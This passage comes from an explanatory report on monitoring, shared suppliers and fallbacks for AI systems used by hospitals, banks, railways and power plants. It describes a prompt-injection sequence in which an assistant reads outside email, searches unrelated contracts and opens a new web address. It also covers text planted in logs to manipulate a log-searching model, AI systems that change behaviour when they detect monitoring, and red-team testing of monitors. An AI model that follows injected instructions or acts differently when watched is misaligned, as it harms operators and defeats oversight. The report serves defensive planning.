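Such an attack is often visible in the sequence of steps. Suppose the railway's assistant reads an email from outside, searches a folder of contracts unrelated to the technician's question, and then opens a web address it has never used. It may have permission for each step, so a tool that checks them one at a time raises no alarm. The railway could instead block new web addresses whenever the assistant has read both outside text and private files in the same task.

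Some attacks don't produce an odd sequence of events. A criminal probing a fraud detector makes ordinary-looking payments, and the bank may notice the pattern only when it groups refused payments by device or shop. If the bank uses a language model to search its logs, an attacker could plant text in them to manipulate that model too, so the model should not be able to delete log entries or turn off alarms.

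Some AI systems may detect when they are being monitored or tested and change their behaviour, which Rao and colleagues list as an obstacle to security monitoring. They cite promising early results from monitoring the reasoning that some models write before answering, but researchers still need to work out how to do this well.

### Testing the monitor with planned attacks

Operators can't learn from live monitoring alone how many attacks it misses. Red-team testing can help, because the testers attack the system with the operator's permission and keep a list of what they tried. CISA and ASD's ACSC include regular red-team tests in their maintenance example, alongside logs and dashboards. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* lists the same combination among the Australian Signals Directorate's recommendations for AI agents.

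Suppose a red team tries 50 attacks on the railway's assistant and the monitor flags 45. The estimated detection rate is 90 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78 to 97 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor detects at least 99 per cent of attacks, the team would need about 300 attempts without a miss. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of attack the team tried, and 300 rewordings of one attack provide much weaker evidence than 300 different attacks.

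The railway's test should also measure how long it takes someone to stop the assistant after the alarm sounds, because Knight Capital's system sent 97 emails that nobody acted on. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises having a way to interrupt or halt agents, and a red-team exercise can reveal whether it works.

A red-team result can become outdated as soon as a railway changes the model or connects a new tool. Live monitoring covers the time until the next test, and the red team can add any attacks it finds to that test. Tests that could move equipment should be run on a copy of the plant's systems. A bank has to label its red team's fake payments, or it may later train its fraud detector on them.

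### Who can see what

No single organisation has a full view of an AI system. The table shows a typical arrangement for a hosted model, though contracts differ and the supplier may also be the cloud host.

| Organisation | What it can usually see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The model's weights and training data, and requests from many customers | What the operator's staff did with an answer, and whether it was right |
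| Operator | Its own requests, tool calls and results | The weights, the training data and attacks on other customers |
| Cloud host | Server load, logins and network traffic | Whether an answer is wrong or harmful |
| Regulator | Documents and reports that it receives | Daily operation |

If someone sends the same hidden instruction to 40 hospitals, each hospital may notice one strange answer and ignore it. The supplier is better placed to notice the pattern, but it may not know that a hospital's pharmacy closes at midnight, which makes a 3 a.m. request from there suspicious.

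Sharing logs would help, but Rao and colleagues note that the logs may contain personal data and that suppliers' privacy commitments to business customers may forbid sharing them. They also cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, which most operators lack, and the team without access failed.

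Some AI use escapes monitoring. Employees may ask AI services work questions through personal accounts, and the maker of an open model can't monitor copies that run on other people's computers. Regulators may not be able to make up for this because, according to a source quoted by Rao and colleagues, many US federal agencies lack the capacity to oversee algorithms.

Operators can use their contracts to improve monitoring. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise them to specify in cloud contracts who is responsible for AI security, incident response and audits. Megas and colleagues recommend logging requests to outside services and the responses. An operator can do this without the supplier's help.

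### Why operators struggle to monitor

The practitioners and papers Rao and colleagues drew on describe a lack of trusted standards. Operators are often unsure what to measure, or what to do when they find an anomaly. The right measures also depend on where the system is used. A series of small payments may be a sign of probing at an online shop but is normal at a railway's ticket machines. One workshop participant said such differences made it hard to build common monitoring tools.

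Even good records can be hard to combine when they come from many computers. If the email server's clock runs two minutes ahead of the parts database's, an order may appear to come before the email that caused it.

The computing and human review needed for monitoring also cost money, and long tasks by AI agents are especially expensive to check. Qualified staff are scarce, and security teams may lack the expertise to recognise an attack on an AI system. Suppliers keep adding features, each of which may need new monitoring before the operator can use it safely, and written standards may be out of date within a year.

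Poor incentives can make all of this worse. If managers reward a team for having fewer alarms, the team can simply raise the threshold.

The worst of these obstacles probably depends on the operator, and Rao and colleagues don't rank them by harm. A small hospital is likely to be short of staff. Standards might help it more than they would help a large bank, because the hospital could buy a standard monitoring service instead of designing its own. The bank can hire specialists, but it has more systems, more releases and more logs to combine.

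### Privacy and the risk of a new target

All this recording creates risks of its own. A hospital assistant's log may contain patients' names and symptoms, and a railway's log reveals which technicians ask basic questions. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that attackers can use a central collection of plant data to plan more targeted damage. The monitoring system could also give an intruder a way into the plant.

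One-way data flow addresses the last of these concerns well. The plant sends selected readings or summaries to a separate system that has no permanent connection back. Some plants enforce this with a data diode, a device that can transmit in only one direction. An intruder who takes over the monitoring computer can't use that link to send commands to a generator, but can still read the exported data or show engineers false results. The plant also loses automatic correction, because a person has to carry any recommendation back. One-way flow doesn't suit a fraud detector, which has to return a decision on every payment.

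Keeping logs for a shorter time limits what a thief can steal. If a hospital's AI assistant handles 2,000 requests a day, a 30-day log contains 60,000 requests and a one-year log contains 730,000. But an investigator who learns of an attack six months later will find no record of it in a 30-day log. The hospital could delete the full text after 30 days, keep versions, identities and tool calls for longer, and suspend deletion when it suspects an attack. It should also avoid training models on the logs without good reason. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that operational data used to train a model may remain in the model for longer, so deleting the log might not remove all the data.

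Another option is to report totals instead of individual requests. A supplier could tell a regulator that it blocked 300 attempted injections in a month without revealing anything a patient wrote. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. Losing detail is a problem for security because an attack on a single patient may disappear in a monthly total. Removing names doesn't always protect privacy, since times and descriptions of activity can help someone identify a user.

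### Does monitoring reduce harm?

There is little measured evidence of how much harm monitoring prevents, and Rao and colleagues did not measure it. The fictional company in the agencies' generator example aims for 25 per cent less downtime and 15 per cent lower maintenance costs, but those are targets for the maintenance model, not for monitoring it. Real incidents are also hard to interpret. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update within days, which suggests that noticing a fault early can limit the harm. The LiteLLM attack, however, seems to have been discovered because the malicious code crashed a computer.

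An operator can estimate part of the benefit of monitoring from how much sooner it discovers attacks. If thieves are taking $5,000 an hour and monitoring cuts the time to discovery from three days to four hours, the loss falls from $360,000 to $20,000. The operator can measure both times by running red-team exercises before and after it introduces monitoring, although real thieves might steal more slowly to avoid notice. A bank has enough fraud to check such an estimate against its actual losses. A power company may go years without a known attack on its AI, so it would have to pool records with other companies to find out whether monitoring had made any difference.

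## Failures shared through common models and suppliers

Hospitals, banks and power companies often get their AI from the same few suppliers, so one failure can affect many of them at once. They may not know that they share a supplier, because the company that sells an AI product often builds it on another company's model and runs it on a third company's computers.

Suppose a hospital buys four AI products from four sellers.

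| Product | Seller | Maker of the model | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note-taking for doctors | A | X | Cloud 1 |
| Appointment chatbot | B | X | Cloud 1 |
| Sepsis alert | C | C | Cloud 1 |
| X-ray sorting | D | D | The hospital's own computers |

The hospital's contracts name only A, B, C and D. But if X's model fails, the hospital loses two products, and if Cloud 1 fails, it loses three.

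The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its 2025 report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, divides the supply chain for generative AI into computer chips, cloud computing, training data, pre-trained models and the applications people use. Chips are the most concentrated layer, and a few global companies dominate cloud computing. Some companies now sell several layers together, so a bank that uses a cloud company's own model depends on that company for both the model and the computing.

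Banks don't always agree on what counts as an outside model. A bank that modifies a supplier's model may report it as the supplier's or as its own, so regulators who add up these reports can underestimate how many banks depend on the same supplier.

Operators can share data sources too. If neighbouring utilities all use the same weather forecast and it misses a cold snap, their demand forecasts will all be too low on the same evening. Each utility will then be looking for spare power when its neighbours have none to sell.

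### One supplier for twenty hospitals

Suppose 20 hospitals each face a 1 per cent chance of losing their AI service in a given year. The expected number of hospitals affected is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, whether they use separate suppliers or share one. The table assumes that separate suppliers fail independently.

| In one year | 20 separate suppliers | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of hospitals affected | 0.2 | 0.2 |
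| Chance that at least one loses its service | 18% | 1% |
| Chance that at least two do | 1.7% | 1% |
| Chance that all 20 do | 1 in 10^40 | 1% |

If the 20 hospitals use separate suppliers, one of them loses its service every five or six years on average, and the others can lend it staff or take some of its patients. If they share one supplier, outages are much rarer, but each outage hits all 20 hospitals at once, so none can help the others.

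Most real cases are somewhere in between. If p is each hospital's chance of losing its service, N the number of hospitals and ρ the correlation between their losses, then

variance of the number affected = N p(1 − p) [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If failures are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the number of hospitals that lose service is about 0.4. If they are perfectly correlated, it rises to 2.0, although the average stays the same. If the hospitals use 20 different suppliers but half of each hospital's risk comes from the same cloud, all 20 still have a 0.5 per cent chance of losing service together.

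A hospital can't learn much about this risk from its own experience. If the yearly chance of a shared failure is 1 per cent, the hospital has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing none in ten years.

### What banks depend on

Finance has the best figures on shared suppliers. In surveys by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, cited by the FSB, British financial firms said third parties had implemented 33 per cent of their AI uses in 2024, up from 17 per cent in 2022. The top three model suppliers made up 44 per cent of those firms named, up from 18 per cent. The top three cloud companies accounted for about three-quarters of cloud use. In Switzerland, many smaller institutions relied entirely on outside suppliers for AI.

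These figures show growing dependence, but they don't measure how much damage a failure would do. The 44 per cent is a share of the suppliers that firms named, so a model that drafts emails may count as much as one that checks payments. The British firms themselves rated only about 16 per cent of the AI uses implemented by third parties as highly material to their business. The survey is two years old. More recently, European Central Bank (ECB) researchers found that banks and asset managers were increasingly using AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

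The ECB found that about one-fifth of cyber incidents at euro area banks between the start of 2025 and September 2026 began at outside suppliers, according to CNA's *Outsourcing is a bigger risk than scams for euro zone banks* (2026). Malicious acts accounted for a relatively small share of the major incidents. Solutions Magazine's *Of the 3,383 incidents recorded in 2025, cybersecurity accounted for only 10%* attributes nearly one-third of major IT incidents across all EU financial firms to outside suppliers. The two figures cover different firms and periods, so they don't show whether the problem is growing. Both include ordinary IT failures, and neither shows how many incidents involved AI.

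The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" amplifies operational risk for companies and public authorities. In December, Dagens PS's *Riksbanken varnar för AI-hot mot bankerna* (2026) reported the ECB's view that AI and shared suppliers together make disruption of the financial system more likely. That is a reasonable judgement about what could happen, but the incident figures don't yet show whether it is right.

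### When similar models make the same mistake

Operators that share a model can also share its errors, even when every computer is running normally. Suppose three banks each use a credit model that wrongly rejects 5 per cent of sound applicants. If the models' errors are independent, a sound applicant who tries all three banks has a 0.0125 per cent chance of being rejected by all of them. If the banks use the same model and the same threshold, the chance is 5 per cent, because an applicant rejected by one bank is rejected by the other two.

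When banks share a fraud detector, criminals can evade it more easily. If they need 60 attempts to find a payment it will miss, they can make three at each of 20 banks, so no bank sees more than three. Once they find a gap, they can use it at all 20.

In financial markets, the danger is that similar models will all trade in the same direction. Suppose ten funds use the same model, and it sells on bad news. The sales push the price down, the model treats the fall as more bad news, and the funds sell again. Human traders might check whether the first fall made sense, so the FSB expects the danger to grow as models act with less supervision.

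The FSB found little empirical evidence that AI has affected markets in this way. It cites a study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume, price variability and the gap between buying and selling prices. The study is good evidence that some investors use ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT makes them trade alike.

The lack of evidence isn't very reassuring, though, because only a few of the authorities the FSB surveyed across 19 jurisdictions gathered data on AI-related market correlations. Direct measures, such as stress tests of how AI models interact, were not available. A regulator can count how many banks use a certain model, but it can't yet calculate how much their shared use adds to the risk of a crash.

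### A cloud outage in October 2025

The cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) had a major failure in Northern Virginia, its largest region, on 19 and 20 October 2025. It lasted about 14 and a half hours, based on the times in AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025).

The fault was in software that automatically manages the addresses of DynamoDB, an AWS database, so programs couldn't find the database. Other AWS services rely on DynamoDB, so customers had trouble starting new virtual computers and running code on demand (InfoQ, 2025), even if they didn't use DynamoDB themselves.

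An Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage began at 7:48 on a Monday morning, British time, and ended that night. The messaging service Signal stopped working, and Slack and Zoom had problems, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*. Mintlify's *AWS US-EAST-1 Regional Control Plane Outage* (2025), a less authoritative account, also lists Lloyds Bank and HMRC, the British tax authority, as affected.

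The database errors lasted less than three hours. Problems in the system that distributes traffic among computers began almost three hours after those errors ended and continued into the afternoon. An operator that had planned only for the time needed to repair the first fault would have reached the end of its plan by early morning in Virginia.

Mintlify adds that many AWS services described as global still depended on control functions in Northern Virginia. A bank might keep a copy of its fraud detector in another region but be unable to switch to it, because the switch command must go through the region that failed. The only sure way to find such a dependency is to try switching while everything still works.

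### When a supplier withdraws a model

Suppliers can also withdraw a model while their computers are running normally. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, wherever they were. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to its statement (quoted in Willison, 2026). It disabled both models for every customer the same day.

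The order didn't require a general shutdown. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) explains that Anthropic cut off all customers to make sure it complied, so even an American hospital with only American staff would have lost access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

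Both models were still offline on 22 June, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Remain Suspended Under US Export-Control Directive* (2026). This is a weak source, which had earlier reported by mistake that Fable 5 was back. If the later report is correct, the suspension lasted at least ten days, many times as long as the AWS outage. Hospital staff who can write notes by hand for an afternoon may find it much harder to do so for ten days, especially if nobody knows when the model will return.

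Extra data centres don't protect against a withdrawal, because the supplier has to disable the model in all of them. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, but a hospital that switched to one overnight would have been installing an untested update. When OpenAI withdrew its faulty GPT-4o update in 2025, it could restore a version customers had already used.

A contract that promises 90 days' notice would not have helped either, since the supplier had only hours. Operators outside the United States have particular reason to plan for this, because a foreign government can cut off a service they rely on. The ECB has raised a related concern about European banks, whose large suppliers tend to be based outside the EU.

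### A second supplier

The obvious remedy is to keep a second supplier ready. Suppose a bank's main AI service and its backup are each unavailable for 10 hours a year, at random times. A year has 8,760 hours, so if the two fail independently, the expected time without either is

10 × 10 / 8,760 hours ≈ 41 seconds a year

But if both services run on the same cloud, and its outages cause 2 of each service's 10 hours of downtime, the bank is without both for at least 2 hours a year. That is still much less than 10 hours, but about 175 times as long as the bank would expect if it assumed the services failed independently.

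Two products with different names may use the same base model. Both would stop working if the model's maker withdrew it, and they would probably share many of its errors. The bank should ask both sellers which model they use, where it runs and what they would switch to if it failed. It should also require them to report any change of model.

Models from different makers can still make similar mistakes if they were trained on similar data. The bank can check this by giving both products the same 1,000 cases. If each gets 100 wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 10. If both are wrong on 60, the backup can keep the service running during an outage, but it isn't much use as a check on the main product's answers.

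A backup needs regular use. If the bank sends it 2 per cent of live requests, staff will notice when a password expires or a new version formats its answers differently. They also have to set its fraud thresholds separately, because a score of 0.80 may mean different things in the two products.

The second supplier also needs enough capacity. Suppose 20 hospitals each send 1,000 requests an hour to the same main supplier, and all use the same backup, which can handle 5,000 extra requests an hour. If the main supplier fails, the backup receives 20,000 extra requests an hour and can handle only a quarter of them, even though each hospital's plan was sensible on its own. Hospitals could avoid this by reserving capacity in advance, though they would have to pay for it even in years when they don't need it.

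Using two suppliers also gives attackers another place to steal data. If each has a 1 per cent yearly chance of leaking a hospital's records, sending records to both raises the chance of a leak to nearly 2 per cent. The FSB warns that relying on too many suppliers can make a firm's systems too complex to manage well. For an appointment chatbot, a telephone line may be a better backup than a second chatbot.

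### Local models and exit plans

An operator can avoid some of these risks by running a downloaded open model on its own computers. A supplier can't remotely disable such a copy, and a cloud outage won't stop it if the data it needs is also stored locally. The FSB notes that small language models need much less computing power than large ones, which makes running a model locally more practical for a task such as sorting maintenance reports.

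The operator then has to do the supplier's work. It needs spare hardware and people who can install security fixes, watch for attacks and test new versions. A small hospital without such staff might reduce its risk from shared outages but have more outages of its own. When the FSB reported in 2025, closed models generally still performed better, though a backup doesn't have to be as good as the model it replaces.

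Running models locally doesn't remove shared errors. If 20 hospitals download the same open model, an attack that works on one copy will probably work on all of them. A supplier that hosts a model could fix it once for all its customers, but hospitals that run their own copies each have to install the fix themselves.

An exit plan sets out how an operator would leave a supplier for good. The bank needs its own copies of what it would use to set up a replacement, such as past payments with their outcomes, test cases, prompts and thresholds. It also needs to know how long the move would take. If choosing a new fraud detector takes three months, testing it takes two and running both systems in parallel takes one, a contract with 90 days' notice leaves a gap of about three months. The bank can negotiate longer notice, prepare some of the work in advance, or make sure it can run on a simpler fallback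 during the gap.

In a November 2025 speech, European Central Bank supervisors warned that banks had outsourced some critical functions that are "difficult or impossible to replace" (ECB, 2025). An exit plan for such a function may look complete and still fail. A bank would find this out before a real emergency if its staff rehearsed rebuilding the service elsewhere, using only what the bank has kept.

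### Whether large suppliers are safer

There is still a good case for using the big suppliers. A large cloud company can employ security specialists around the clock, which few hospitals can afford. The ECB says large providers often have privileged access to the AI models that are best at cyber security, and the expertise to use them. So outsourcing to them could make banks more resilient.

Suppose that moving all 20 hospitals to one large supplier cuts each hospital's yearly risk of losing its service from 1 per cent to 0.25 per cent. Each hospital is better off by its own calculation, and the expected number affected each year falls from 0.2 to 0.05. But the chance that five or more lose their service in the same year rises from about one in 700,000 to one in 400.

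Which arrangement is better depends on the service. For note-taking, having fewer failures on average probably matters most, because a doctor can type notes for a day. For payments, a rare failure at every bank at once could do more harm than several small ones, since customers couldn't use another bank's card instead. The ECB wants banks to advise customers to hold enough cash for such a case.

Even if only one-fifth of banks' cyber incidents began at suppliers, that doesn't show that suppliers are safer. To compare the risks, one would have to know how many services banks outsource and how serious each failure was.

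AI may also be making shared weaknesses more dangerous by speeding up the discovery of software flaws. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, lists shared exposures through critical suppliers among the resulting concerns in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). A large supplier may patch faster than a bank would, but if it takes too long, all its customers are exposed at once.

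### Oversight of critical suppliers

A single bank has little power to inspect a global cloud company. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) addresses this by putting suppliers critical to finance under direct EU oversight. The act also covers banks, insurers and investment firms.

The EU's three financial supervisory authorities named the first 19 critical IT suppliers on 18 November 2025. They began with registers in which financial firms list their contracts for IT services (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). Together, these registers can reveal a concentration that no bank could see from its own contracts. The list of critical suppliers includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. Each supplier has one of the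 three authorities as its lead overseer (RegTech Analyst, *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?*).

Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes the list as including companies that provide cloud services, data centres, networks and specialised financial technology. That description has no separate category for makers of AI models, though some of the cloud companies also sell models. If a bank buys a chatbot from a small firm that uses another company's model, supervisors will see the model's maker only if the registers trace the service that far.

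Banks still have to manage their own dependence on suppliers. The ECB asked them to submit action plans for defending against AI-powered attacks by 31 October 2026. Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026) reports that the plans include identifying where banks rely on outside software and getting suppliers to confirm that they are prepared. A supplier's assurance is weaker evidence than a successful test, particularly if the supplier has never had to restore service to all its customers at once.

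Oversight can push a supplier to fix weaknesses before they cause an outage, but it can't provide a replacement during one or stop a foreign government from ordering a supplier to withdraw a model. DORA also applies only to finance. A hospital that uses the same cloud as a bank may benefit from fixes the overseers demand, but the overseers have no duty to check whether the hospital's sepsis alert would keep working if the cloud failed.

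## Falling back when the AI component fails

A fallback is a simpler automatic or manual way of running a service when staff can't trust the AI component. It is meant to keep the service going, perhaps less well, when the AI is wrong, slow, unavailable or under attack. For example, a hospital that loses its sepsis alert in a cloud outage needs another way to monitor patients. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) calls the ability to keep a service going through such failures resilience, and distinguishes it from reliability, which means preventing failures before deployment.

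Staff can't switch to a fallback until they know the AI has failed. When a fraud detector stops responding, payments pile up within seconds, but when a sepsis alert stops working, nurses see no alarms, just as they would if no patient had sepsis. To detect this kind of failure, the hospital can send the alert system an invented patient's readings every few minutes and warn staff if no score comes back. This test won't catch a system that returns wrong scores, so the hospital also needs its usual drift tests and attack monitoring.

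### From one refused answer to a full stop

Operators usually have options between trusting an AI system completely and shutting down the service. The table lists them, starting with the least disruptive.

| Fallback | Example | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse one output | Hospital software discards a risk score based on an impossible blood result | A nurse has to assess that patient without a score |
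| Restrict the system | A railway lets its assistant answer questions but not order parts | Staff order the parts themselves |
| Hand over to simpler automation | A bank replaces its fraud detector with fixed payment rules | It blocks more honest customers and misses more fraud |
| Run the service manually | Grid staff set power stations' output by telephone | Control is slower and takes more people |
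| Stop safely | A power station closes its fuel valves | The service itself |

Whether to refuse a single score or switch the whole ward to manual checks depends on how many scores the fault affects. If one blood sample was contaminated, refusing one score is enough. If the laboratory has changed its units, the software will keep refusing scores, and nurses may not realise that the alert now covers hardly any patients. The hospital could set a second rule that switches the ward to manual checks when the software refuses more than, say, 5 per cent of scores in an hour.

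A second AI supplier can also take over during an outage, but it isn't a simpler way of running the service and may fail in the same way as the first.

### A simple controller behind an advanced one

In 2001, Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the simplex design, which lets a plant use an advanced controller that nobody can fully verify. It works like this:

1. Engineers set the limits that the plant must never exceed, such as a pressure of 60 bar in a pipe.
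2. They build a simple controller, verify it thoroughly, and work out the states from which it can always keep the plant within those limits. These states form the recoverable region. A pipe at 59 bar with the pressure rising fast is still within the limit, but it may be too late for any controller to keep it there.
3. The advanced controller, which could be an AI model, runs the plant inside the recoverable region, where it may save fuel or reduce wear.
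4. A monitor repeatedly checks whether the plant could leave that region before the next chance to switch. If it could, the monitor gives control to the simple controller.

For many plants, engineers can describe the region with a function V of the plant's state x that behaves like stored energy. If V always falls while the simple controller is in charge, and every state with V(x) ≤ 1 is within the limits, the simple controller can recover from any of those states. The monitor therefore has to switch to it before V reaches 1.

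The main advantage is that nobody has to prove anything about the AI model, because safety depends on the simple controller, the monitor and the switch, which are much easier to test. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used methods from the older 747.

### How delay sets the margin

Suppose the pipe normally runs at 50 bar, and the AI controller can raise the pressure by at most 0.4 bar per second. The monitor takes a reading every 2 seconds, the switch takes 1 second, and the simple controller's valve needs 5 seconds to stop the rise. The sensor may read up to 0.5 bar too low. If the pressure keeps rising at the full rate until the valve has done its work, then

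margin = worst rate × (detection + switching + response) + sensor error

= 0.4 × (2 + 1 + 5) + 0.5 = 3.7 bar

The monitor therefore has to switch when the reading reaches 56.3 bar. The table compares this with two slower arrangements.

| Arrangement | Total delay | Margin | Switch at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic switch after one high reading | 8 seconds | 3.7 bar | 56.3 bar |
| Automatic switch after three high readings in a row | 12 seconds | 5.3 bar | 54.7 bar |
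| A person who needs a minute to react | 67 seconds | 27.3 bar | 32.7 bar |

Waiting for three high readings keeps a single faulty reading from triggering a switch, but it leaves the AI controller a smaller pressure range to operate in. The person would have to take over at 32.7 bar, far below the normal pressure, so training could not make manual control an adequate fallback for this fault. Engineers could change that by limiting how far the AI can move the valve. If the pressure could rise by only 0.1 bar per second, the same person could safely wait until 52.8 bar.

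The calculation is reliable only if its inputs are accurate. The monitor should have its own sensor, in case an intruder falsifies the readings that the AI controller uses. Someone may also install a larger pump, which can increase the worst-case rate, without telling the people who set the threshold.

The design also needs a safe region that instruments can measure and a simple controller that can do the job. When a railway's maintenance assistant gives a false answer, it doesn't cross any boundary that instruments can detect. The boundary is easier to define for a driverless taxi in city traffic, but nobody has a simple, verified program that can drive the rest of the trip.

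### What a safe state means in different sectors

Automated vehicles usually fall back by stopping. SAE International, which sets engineering standards, defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. Some automated cars first ask a person in the driver's seat to take over. A driverless taxi has to reach the minimal risk condition by itself, ideally by pulling over. Because the definition is about crash risk, a car can meet it while blocking a fire engine.

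Stock exchanges can stop trading more easily than banks can stop payments. In the United States, a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 share index normally halts trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13 per cent does so again, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. A broker can also disconnect its own software. Knight Capital lost an average of about $10 million a minute while its faulty software ran in 2012, so disconnecting it after five minutes would probably have prevented most of the loss. Most investors can wait 15 minutes, although a halt blocks those who urgently need to sell. A customer paying for petrol can't wait that long, so a bank needs fixed rules that keep payments moving when its fraud detector fails.

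An electricity grid can't pause, because supply has to match demand at every moment. If the AI load forecast fails, the utility can base its forecast on consumption on the same day a week earlier, corrected for temperature. If that raises the typical forecast error from 2 to 5 per cent, a utility expecting demand of 10,000 megawatts might keep another 300 megawatts in reserve. Grids also have conventional devices that adjust generators or disconnect customers when the frequency falls. After the 2015 attack on Ukrainian distributors, staff went to substations, closed the circuit breakers by hand and restored power within hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them.

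If a hospital's sepsis software fails, nurses can calculate a risk score on paper. Britain's National Early Warning Score adds points for an abnormal pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure and a few other signs, and a high total means a nurse should call for urgent help. But nurses may take these measurements only every few hours, whereas software can update a sepsis score every 15 minutes. The hospital may need to check its sickest patients more often while the software is off.

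### Stopped taxis in a blacked-out city

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and waits for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a sudden rise in these requests created a backlog.

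Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to California's utilities regulator. The first signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars handled them without notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve it. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

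After a city hearing in March 2026, San Francisco's transportation authority (SFCTA) reported that at least three Waymo taxis had obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. (SFCTA's figure of over 1,500 stalled taxis seems to be a count of stops, not cars.) At 5:46 p.m., the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). The mayor didn't get confirmation that the reported locations were clear until 8:24 p.m.

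A car that waits at a dark junction is unlikely to hit anyone, so waiting made sense for each car. But all the cars relied on the same remote workers and needed help at the same time. Suppose 800 cars normally send 400 requests an hour and the staff can answer 600. If a blackout triples the requests to 1,200 an hour, the queue grows by 600 an hour. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait 30 minutes. With a third more staff, it would still wait 15 minutes. The real queue would grow a little more slowly, because a waiting car doesn't send new requests.

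If the cars sent half as many requests to remote workers during the blackout, there would be no queue. Waymo can now reduce requests by marking an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context. It has also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. At the hearing, company representatives described more training for emergency hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. They declined to disclose the ratio of remote workers to cars, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the next queue would be shorter.

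Extra staff can't help a car that has lost its connection. The power cut also affected mobile networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes, and an earthquake could disrupt them much more. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University wants regulators to make companies prove that they can handle an earthquake, and Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants regulators to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

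A stopped car doesn't stay safe indefinitely. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymo cars idling in holiday traffic in July 2026 ran out of battery and blocked the road for hours. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that the company paused its San Francisco service again in November, after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams. This time Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, by its own account in The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. The smaller fleet probably limited the disruption, but the full pause came too late for the cars already stuck.

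### Failsafe provisions for industrial plants

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plant operators to set thresholds for when to return to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's outputs no longer meet performance or safety requirements. The agencies give no figures because the right ones depend on the plant. An operator might return a generator to conventional control if the model's predicted temperature differs from the measured one by more than 5 degrees for ten minutes.

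Operators also need to be able to act on such a threshold. The agencies advise them to negotiate contracts that specify when AI features can be turned off and give the operator control over doing so. Operators should also ask whether a product can work without a constant connection to the internet or the supplier's cloud. Their existing safety procedures and incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

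Turning off an AI model can disable other components that rely on it. For example, a pump's alarm may stop working if it uses the model's estimate of the flow. An inventory of these components would help engineers find such an alarm before they turn off the model. The agencies also suggest training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or the sound and feel of a machine.

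The agencies oppose using language models for safety decisions in OT, so a language model shouldn't decide when to switch controllers. It could still summarise the event for staff afterwards. The agencies don't report how many plants have a working fallback.

### Whether people can still take over

A manual fallback assumes that staff can still do the work. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, with doctors who look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. The doctors' AI system marks suspicious spots on the camera video. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer.

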